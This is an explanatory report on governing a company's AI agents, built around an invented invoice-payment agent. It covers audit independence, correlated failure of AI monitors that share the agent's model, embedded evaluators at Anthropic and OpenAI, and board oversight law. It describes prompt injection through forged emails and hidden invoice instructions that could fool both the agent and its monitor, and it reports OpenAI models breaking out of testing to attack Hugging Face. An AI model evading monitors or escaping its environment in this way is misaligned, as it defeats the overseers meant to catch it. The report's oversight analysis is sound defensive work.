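The invoice process also has two competing goals, to pay on time and to avoid fraud. If one agent reads invoices, another matches them and a third schedules payments, each can do its part correctly while none checks why a supplier of ten years has a new bank account. The company could give one agent the job of checking each payment from start to finish, with the power to hold it. This control could still fail, and a person would have to answer for the whole process, including the handovers.

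Investigators may also struggle to explain a failure involving several agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: the records are incomplete, the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there is no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs help with the first two cases but not the third. They propose assigning accountability in advance to roles, such as the system's owner, whoever approves its actions and whoever runs each control. The company then knows who has to explain a loss even if investigators never find a single cause.

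Like NIST, they want each agent to have its own identifier tied to a named owner, and they want the same for every running copy of an agent. Shutting down an agent should also shut down any helpers it started, and each helper should have a time limit in case that fails.

Accountability is weaker still when the agents belong to different organisations. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it commits to more than the corrected limit. The seller's agent has done nothing wrong, so the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the terms before committing, and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period before a deal becomes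 final. They also propose a shared log in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions.

### Is the owner a scapegoat?

The head of accounts payable can't look at each of 20,000 invoices a month. It may seem unfair to make that person answer for a payment that a model approved in seconds and that nobody could have supervised. Naming an owner might only decide in advance who gets blamed.

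Some owners can't reduce their agent's permissions, so they have authority only on paper, like Robodebt's staff. Blaming them protects whoever refused to reduce the permissions.

But the decisions that matter most are usually the ones people make about how the agent operates, rather than the ones it makes in seconds. Someone decided that the agent could edit bank details, that nobody would check payments below $5,000, and that weekend alerts could wait until Monday. People had weeks to consider those choices and could have changed them at any time. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that oversight has to shift towards guardrails and controls that keep up with agents, because people can't. The owner should answer for those arrangements and for acting on the monitoring results.

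The owner also needs some protection. Suppose the owner asked in writing in May to remove the agent's right to edit bank details, and the finance director refused because removing it would slow down payments. If a thief uses that right in July, the finance director should answer for the refusal, and the written request shows who made the choice. An owner who asks for a necessary control and does not get it should be able to switch the agent off or give up the role without penalty.

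Some losses will still occur that nobody could reasonably have prevented, for instance when a fraudster has also taken over the supplier's phone line. The agent's owner then has to explain what happened and propose changes, but punishing them would mainly teach the next owner to hide problems. The company should bear such a loss as part of the residual risk its board accepted. If no manager with real authority will own the agent even on these terms, the company should probably not be running it.

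## Independence: how far an assessor's word can be relied on

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent sends the board a report from an outside laboratory that tested the agent and found it safe. The head of accounts payable agrees, and internal audit has found only minor problems. All three may be right, but the vendor paid the laboratory, the head of accounts payable chose the agent, and the internal auditors work for the company that uses the agent and employs its owner.

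An assessor is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result can influence it. The four powers that matter most are appointing the assessor, paying them, dismissing them and editing what they write. A vendor that chose the assessor, paid the fee, approved the final text and can hire someone else next year has all four, even if it did nothing improper.

An assessor needs competence and access as well as independence. Competence is the ability to find what is wrong, and access is what the assessor is allowed to see. A retired bank inspector with no ties to the company is independent but may never have heard of prompt injection. The vendor's chief engineer knows the agent thoroughly and can see all of it, but isn't independent. An independent security specialist who is given only the written payment policy can't tell whether the agent's account can edit bank details.

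Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Insiders see more, outsiders depend less

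An internal auditor can read the invoice agent's logs, talk informally with the clerk and observe a payment run unannounced, but is less independent because the company pays their salary. An outside firm has other clients and can afford to lose this one, but it may have only three weeks to do the assessment and see only documents that management chose.

Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to see internal audits of AI as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. They consider external audits more objective, but warn that one done after launch may come too late to prevent some of the harm.

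Internal audit's main protection is that it answers to the board. This works if the board's audit committee appoints the head of internal audit, sets their pay, must agree to any dismissal and receives reports unedited. A finance director who wants the invoice agent to succeed then can't punish an auditor for criticising it.

Reporting to the board protects internal auditors less if the finance director still writes the head of audit's appraisal or proposes the audit budget. The board may meet only a few times a year, whereas auditors deal with managers every week and may hope for a job in finance later. Managers can fail to mention things that auditors don't know. Reporting to the board also doesn't protect auditors from the board itself, which may not welcome bad news about an agent whose savings it has already announced to shareholders.

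An audit committee can partly check whether internal audit's assessment of an AI agent was independent. It can meet the head of internal audit without managers in the room, ask whether anyone requested changes to the report on the agent, and compare the first draft with the final one.

### Grading an audit's independence

Auditors have started to use AI agents to check other AI agents, and the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Independence rules about people and money don't cover this problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. These include the principal, meaning whoever controls the auditor, and the substrate, meaning the technology an AI system depends on, including its model, tools, safeguards and hosting.

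| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what technology do the auditor and the agent share? | Evidence: who could have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and safeguards | The agent, because it wrote the account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The provider or operator that controls the logs |
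| 2 | An outside organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after the event, because an outsider can verify the signed log |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Nobody, even at the time, unless they break the secure hardware that produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three because, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue, someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness. An auditor controlled by the company will sign whatever the company asks, a tool with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support a false account.

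Suppose internal audit buys a tool that rechecks the invoice agent's matches every night. The tool uses the same model and connection to the company's systems as the agent, and it reads logs that the agent's provider controls. The principal grade is 1, the substrate grade 0 and the evidence grade 1, so the audit's overall grade is 0. An agent that certified its own work would get the same overall grade. A hidden instruction that fools the agent will probably fool the tool too, and it might fool any monitor built on a language model.

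Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the effect with a model that engineers use for backup systems that fail together:

chance that both miss a fault = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*²

Here *c* is the chance that a shared weakness makes both miss the fault, and *q* is the chance that each one misses it for some other reason. Suppose the agent and the tool each miss 10% of faults. If they share no weaknesses, *c* is 0 and *q* is 0.1, so 1% of faults get past both. If shared weaknesses cause 90% of their misses, *c* is 0.09 and *q* is about 0.011, so about 9% get past both.

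Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100, and the tool catches about ten of those instead of 90. If internal audit reports only 60% of what the tool catches, about six of the 100 end up in a report. Adding more copies of the tool shrinks only the second term of the formula, so the proportion of faults missed by the agent and every copy never falls below *c*.

A tool from another developer helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In research that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The judges were scoring text, so the figure may not carry over to audits. A fixed rule that compares the invoice, order and delivery record avoids the problem for the cases it covers, and so does an auditor who matches a sample by hand, because neither relies on a language model.

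The table below gives the model's results for five ways of auditing an agent like this one. Each percentage is the chance that the audit both catches and reports something the agent missed.

| Who audits, and how | Grades for principal, substrate and evidence | Overall grade | Hidden instruction in an invoice | Operator rewrites the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
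| Outside firm, same model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Internal audit, separate technology, records from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, separate technology, records from secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% |

These figures rest on assumptions, and nobody has measured them on real audits. Under other plausible assumptions, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. It also excludes anything the human auditors find on their own. But the comparison between the second and third rows is hard to dismiss. A company that pays a prestigious firm to check its invoices with the same model the agent uses may learn less about hidden instructions than its own auditors could with different technology.

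The overall grade hides a good deal, so it is better to read the three grades separately. The internal audit in the third row gets an overall grade of 1, yet in the model it catches more hidden instructions than an audit with a 2 on every axis (45.8%). The scheme also treats internal audit like any other second team in the organisation, which seems harsh if the audit committee actually holds the four powers.

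An audit can earn a high grade even if the auditors didn't ask sensible questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that such a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". Because even an authentic log can be incomplete, they want auditors to state what each record covers and leaves out. They also cap the substrate grade at 1 if a supplier won't disclose which model its auditing tool uses, and they require a named person to sign the opinion.

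### The White House Accord

The invented company can test its own agent, but it has to rely on the developer for much of what it believes about the underlying model. Developers have recently promised to let outsiders check their work.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. These layers correspond only roughly to the three lines model.

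| Layer in the accord | Nearest part of the three lines model |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use | The first line, with some second-line work |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix problems | The second line or internal audit |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | None, because external assurance is outside the three lines |
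| An independent board committee that receives reports from the others and ensures that problems are fixed | The board |

External assessment makes sense as a separate layer because the public rarely sees what internal auditors find. The second layer is vaguely defined. It could include either a compliance team that answers to the chief executive or an internal audit team that answers to the board, although a board should rely on them to very different degrees. However, the accord has both internal and external auditors report to the board committee.

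The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws may follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". A company that signs can still choose its auditor, decide what the auditor sees and end the arrangement.

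### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, what it calls employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian account, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues.

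METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That right was broader than the categories in the October announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know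 what kind of evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it shows.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the finding about the threshold.

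An earlier evaluation shows that an unpaid assessor is not necessarily independent. METR was not paid to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, along with background from its own earlier work. Relying this much on the developer's information weakens the evidence behind an assessment, however independent the assessor is.

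*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

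Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. Giving up the veto answers part of the criticism by limiting Anthropic's power to edit, but Anthropic keeps the power to dismiss the assessors. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though unlike a bank, it can presumably end the team's access. The social ties are harder to judge because the field is small, and a rule excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might exclude most of the people competent to do the work.

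### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has a defined topic. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

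Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

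| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and staff |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A set topic for each assessor, for six weeks (Transluce) or four months (Apollo Research) |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information (Apollo Research), or intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce) |
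| Publication | No veto | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are better for METR in every row, at least on paper, but some of OpenAI's are still worth copying. Transluce will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. An assessor at the invented company would benefit from a similar right to go to the audit committee if the agent's owner refused access.

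Information from staff is more restricted. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research as saying that it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

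In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. She says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing". If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about a manager might keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

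Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations in general. It requires evaluators to publish rules for disclosing the flaws they find, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows this requirement. Transluce tells developers about security holes before it tells the public, because criminals could exploit them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, but for a finding that is merely embarrassing, it mostly lets the company choose when the news comes out.

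### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute concerns how they handled sensitive information and dealt with outside organisations. NPR reported that the dismissals raised questions about OpenAI's commitment to embedded assessments.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend their conduct. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The three say he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still writing at the time. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders and kept his managers informed. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive, through access that IT had failed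 to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

The letter doesn't establish who is right, because it gives only the side of the researchers, who have an obvious interest in their own version. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, but OpenAI may also have enforced rules that nobody had made clear.

For anyone relying on an assessment of OpenAI, the reasons for the dismissals may matter less than their effect on the remaining staff. According to the letter, the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is true, assessors will hear less from them even if every dismissal was justified. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whatever the reasons for the dismissals were.

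They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors much more tightly. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so the first fear was wrong. The assessors' access is narrower than Altman had promised, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused this. On X, Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise".

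### Certificates that the certified company pays for

The invoice agent's vendor may offer a certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, instead of an assessment. The company that wants the certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier. Ghanem and Al-Bander say most outside audits of algorithms work the same way, and give them a score of 2 out of 3 for control of the auditor.

A strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. Even if every certifier is honest, a vendor can get a misleading certificate by applying to several. Suppose each certifier has a 30% chance of passing a weak agent, and their decisions are independent. A vendor that applies to three has a 66% chance of getting at least one certificate (1 − 0.7³), and its customers won't hear about the refusals.

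A certificate can be valuable even if the vendor pays for it. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and a certifier that passed everyone would soon find that its certificates had lost their value. A certificate is more reliable if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the certifier publishes refusals and withdrawals, and the vendor has to disclose earlier attempts at certification. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for certifiers of AI management systems, covers their impartiality. But Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it doesn't cover whether certifiers share technology with the system being assessed or rely on records that someone could alter.

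Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is an extreme case. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, so it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, although depending on the product also gives it a reason to want faults found. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet.

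An insurer might fill that gap for the invoice agent. An insurer that has to pay when the agent sends money to a thief has good reason to appoint a strict assessor before it sells the policy.

### What to ask about any assessment

A reader can learn a lot about an assessment before reaching its conclusions. Good assessors answer most of these questions in the report itself:

- Who chose the assessor, who paid, and could they have switched to another after a bad result?
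- Who saw the report before publication, and what did they change or remove?
- What did the assessor ask to see and not get?
- Did the evidence come from the organisation under assessment, and could anyone have altered it?
- Did the assessor use an AI tool, and does it run on the same model as the agent?
- Which version of the agent did the assessor examine, with which permissions?
- Has the assessor shown that it can find faults, for example by catching planted ones?
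- Has it ever published a finding that a client disliked?

The laboratory report on the invoice agent would do badly on the first two questions, but the board needn't discard it. An assessor's findings deserve more trust when they go against the interests of whoever is paying than when they favour them. If the assessor reports on page 30 that the agent obeyed three of 200 malicious emails, the board can probably believe it, because the vendor would have preferred to leave it out.

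## What the board needs to know and how it decides

Even if the invoice agent's assessor is trustworthy, the company still has to decide whether to run the agent. Management chooses the model, sets up the accounts, tests the controls and repairs what breaks. The board oversees that work, and COSO treats this oversight as a separate principle. Directors decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the evidence shows that management has stayed within that limit.

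A director who rewrites the agent's instructions is doing management's job, probably badly, and can no longer judge the result independently. But the board does need to decide how much risk to accept. If it only listens to a presentation on AI, whoever configured the payment system makes that decision instead.

Few boards would vote on every agent, so the board could set a rule for which ones come to it or its audit committee, such as any agent that could lose more than $100,000 before somebody stopped it. The invoice agent qualifies because without a cap it could pay out $15 million over a weekend.

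### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have helped define what directors must oversee. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court said directors needn't run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. The Court of Chancery read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Shareholders of Caremark, a healthcare company, claimed its directors should have known employees were breaking a law against paying for patient referrals.

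In the Caremark case, the court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need in time. The board can use its business judgement to decide how detailed the system should be, and no system will catch everything. Directors would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, a test the court called "quite high". It thought a demanding test would benefit shareholders by making qualified people more willing to serve as directors. It found the claims against Caremark's directors "extremely weak" and approved a modest settlement.

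In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this test and divided it into two parts. Directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then "consciously failed" to monitor them. Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors knew they weren't doing their duty. A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

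The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. A regulator had found board oversight inadequate, and the lower court accepted that weak controls had kept information from the board. The directors still won. The bank had a compliance officer who presented to the board every year and a board committee that oversaw the programme every quarter.

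Shareholders got further in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. According to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the complaint described a board that had no food safety committee, received no regular food safety reports, and kept minutes that didn't mention repeated positive tests for listeria. The directors pointed to the company's sanitation manuals and outside audits. The court let the lawsuit proceed but did not find the directors liable.

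*Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), by the law firm Jones Day, says the court's ruling was no "sea change" and quotes its demand that boards "make a good faith effort—i.e., try". *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019), by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that Delaware courts don't examine afterwards how effective a board's oversight system was. A board can therefore meet the legal standard and still oversee an AI agent badly.

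None of the three cases involved AI. Paying invoices is probably less central to most companies than food safety is to an ice cream maker, though a company that sells payment services run by agents would be closer to Blue Bell's position. The Blue Bell case may also matter to a company whose engineers keep excellent logs but whose board never hears about agents, since the ice cream maker's controls below board level didn't get the lawsuit dismissed.

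In Australia, directors' duties of care and diligence apply "squarely" to the governance of AI agents, according to *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a law firm's guide (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The guide also says organisations will generally be liable for what their AI systems do, even when no one explicitly told them to do it.

### Turning risk appetite into limits

A board that declares a "low appetite for fraud" hasn't told the payment team what to configure. The board could set these limits for the invoice agent.

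| Limit | What the board decides | How the company applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | $25,000 a day and $100,000 from one fraud | The payment system caps payments into bank accounts added or changed in the past 30 days |
| Actions never delegated | Changing bank details, creating or approving orders, altering its own limits or logs | The agent's account lacks these rights |
| Time to stop | 30 minutes after anyone notices a problem, at any hour | Staff hold a drill every quarter, sometimes at a weekend |
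| Events that suspend the agent | A payment to an unconfirmed account, an unapproved change to a limit, a silent monitor, an untested model version | The payment system blocks the agent until someone other than the project's sponsor restarts it |

A weekend failure can use up four daily caps, so the daily cap has to fall from $50,000 to $25,000 to keep the loss within $100,000. The company could instead keep the $50,000 cap and pay someone to answer alerts at weekends, because a failure that ends within two hours spans two days at most. The payment system also needs a $100,000 cap on any 30-day period to limit losses from slow frauds. Genuine payments above either cap wait for a clerk.

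These caps don't cover payments to long-standing accounts. Mistakes there are usually recoverable, but the board should set a separate, higher limit for them.

Evans and colleagues use the term "bright lines" for actions that agents must never take alone, such as irreversible or high-value transactions above a set threshold. They also want staff without specialist knowledge to be able to stop an agent immediately.

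Only events that should never happen ought to suspend the agent. If every wrong payment suspended it, an error rate of 0.1% would stop the agent about 20 times a month, and managers would soon look for a way to disable the suspension. An unapproved change to a payment limit is a better trigger. It would have stopped the agent in August, when the developer raised the limit.

### A one-page report

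Suppose the company now has 14 agents. The board could follow them with one page each quarter, like this one.

| Line | This quarter | What a director might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 14, up from 9 | How did you look for agents that nobody had registered? |
| Agents without an owner | 1 | Why is it still running? |
| Access exceptions | 1: the invoice agent can still create purchase orders | Who accepted this, and until when? |
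| Incidents and near misses | 1 incident, 6 near misses | Which control stopped each near miss? |
| Time to detect a planted event | Median 5 minutes, slowest 60 hours | What could the agent have done in 60 hours? |
| Overdue audit findings | 1, now 45 days late: a developer can raise the payment cap | Who hasn't fixed it, and why? |
| Changes since the last approval | A new model for the invoice agent, new tools for two others | Which tests did you repeat? |

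An access exception is a right that an account has but doesn't need for its task. A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but was stopped, such as when an agent obeys a forged email and the payment system blocks the payment. A rise in near misses may only mean that staff are reporting more of them. If the agent reads thousands of emails from strangers and the report shows no near misses for a year, a director should ask whether anyone is checking for them.

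The last line helps directors see whether the evidence behind their approval still applies.

Percentages can make this report misleadingly reassuring. Thirteen of the 14 agents passed their access review, a pass rate of 93%, but those 13 summarise documents and draft replies. The one that failed is the invoice agent, the only one that can make payments.

Many of the sample measures in PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) are percentages of this kind, such as the share of high-risk systems that pass validation. PwC also recommends extra reporting on the systems that create the greatest exposure, which should bring the invoice agent to the board's attention. A simpler precaution is to list every exception next to the percentage.

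Managers can also mislead a board by choosing what to include. According to the law firm Troutman, Blue Bell's management presented only favourable information on food safety while problems grew. Internal audit should therefore check the figures in the agent report and be free to add any exceptions that management left out. The White House Accord similarly has auditors report to a board committee.

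### How warnings reach directors

Some warnings never reach a quarterly report because a manager has already dismissed them. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

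The employees said OpenAI took no extra security measures in response, according to 凤凰网's retelling, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to move faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

The employees' warning is well evidenced, because the newspaper saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed rests on unnamed employees. Hindsight may also make the warning look clearer than it was, because the press rarely reports warnings that come to nothing. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack.

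Still, the executives' reported answer was about the release date, not whether the employees were right. Executives often have to make such trade-offs, but a board that has set limits on risk should hear when management puts a deadline ahead of a specific warning about a serious danger, even if the board agrees with the decision.

A company can have a reporting channel that doesn't work. Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, told the newspaper that his team used OpenAI's official programme to report a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. He said the report made no progress until he contacted friends at OpenAI and its chief information security officer, who responded promptly. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. A company can test its own channel the way it tests its alerts, by sending a realistic warning and timing the response.

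Warning the board may not be enough. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), based on interviews with five people, says employees took concerns about OpenAI's security to top leaders and the board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. One of the sources said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

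*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) argues that OpenAI's board should be liable if it does nothing. But under the test in *Stone v. Ritter*, shareholders would have to show that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. That would probably not be true of directors who heard a warning, questioned management and accepted a mistaken answer.

At the invented company, a clerk might notice that colleagues have stopped phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details. If the clerk reports this to a manager who is under pressure to clear a backlog, the manager may not pass it on. The clerk needs a way to reach the head of internal audit or the chair of the audit committee directly, without risking their job. The audit committee could also receive a list of the warnings that management decided not to act on, with the reason for each decision and the name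 of the person who made it.

### Three decisions

Suppose management brings the board three different proposals for the invoice agent.

| | Small payments | Small payments and bank details | Large payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Schedule payments up to $5,000 into confirmed accounts | The same, and change suppliers' bank details | Schedule payments up to $250,000 with no approval step |
| Evidence in favour | The cap worked in every test, and 300 routine matches had no errors | The same, and the agent resisted 300 forged emails | A good benchmark score, a vendor's certificate and six months without a loss |
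| Weaknesses | The sample can't rule out 190 errors a month | A fraudster can keep trying new wording | The owner can't stop the agent, the log omits approvals and nobody has held a stop drill |
| Decision | Approve | Approve with narrower access | Refuse |

For the small payments, if the auditor has also confirmed that developers can no longer raise the cap and that staff stopped the agent in 25 minutes on a Saturday, the main doubt is about ordinary errors. At an average overpayment of $300, 190 errors a month would cost $57,000, although the company could ask suppliers it knows to return most of that. The board can reasonably accept this risk while the company checks more matches each month to narrow the estimate. The approval should lapse after a year, or earlier if the company changes the model.

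The agent didn't obey any of the 300 forged emails, which supports the request to let it change bank details, but that result is still consistent with up to 1% of forgeries succeeding. If the company receives 20 forged requests a month, a 1% success rate would mean 2.4 successful frauds a year. At $48,000 each, the loss in the earlier example, they would cost about $115,000 a year.

The true rate may be lower or higher, but the company would save little in return. It changes bank details about 60 times a quarter, and if a clerk spends 15 minutes confirming each change, the work takes about 60 hours a year. The board should approve the payments and leave the bank details to the clerks.

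The large payments have the most impressive paperwork, but it is mostly about the model and the vendor. The board has no evidence that anyone at the company could stop the agent or reconstruct who approved what. A single wrong payment of $250,000 would also be two and a half times the board's $100,000 limit, and six months without a loss doesn't make up for either problem.

Management may suggest approving the large payments now and fixing the problems by the end of the year. The board would then be accepting the full risk until the repairs were finished, and nobody would feel much pressure to finish them. It is better to refuse and list what would change the decision: an owner who can switch the agent off, a log that records approvals, a successful weekend drill and an approval step for large payments. The drawback of refusing is that clerks have to keep doing the work, so management should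 know exactly what to show the board when it asks again.

### Published questions for directors

Directors can find plenty of ready-made lists of questions to ask about AI, many of them from firms that sell advice on it. These firms may profit both when a company adopts agents and when it worries about them, so their lists tend to encourage ambition as well as caution.

PwC offers boards 19 questions, four of them in its chapter on risks and controls. The others cover topics such as competitors, investment and staff, and PwC wants boards to challenge whether management is moving "bold enough and fast enough". KPMG's 13 questions include more on controls, such as whether management knows what its AI systems may do and who is responsible for them. Evans and colleagues, whose guide ends with an advertisement for their law firm's AI advisory team, focus more on agents. They ask "What things won't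 we let AI agents do?" and whether the company can shut an agent down immediately.

Sanatkumar (2026), a director of several New Zealand companies, writes in *IMHO* that she wishes more boards would ask whether they are using AI to serve their customers or just for the sake of the technology. Asking this could stop a pointless project before it starts, but it wouldn't have revealed that the invoice agent was using a departed supervisor's account.

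The most useful questions are hard to answer with a general assurance. PwC suggests asking management to describe the most significant issue it has dealt with since the last meeting and how it resolved it. A manager who can't think of one either had no significant issues or isn't looking for them. By contrast, it is easy to answer "yes" to KPMG's question about whether the board is investing enough in its own understanding of AI.

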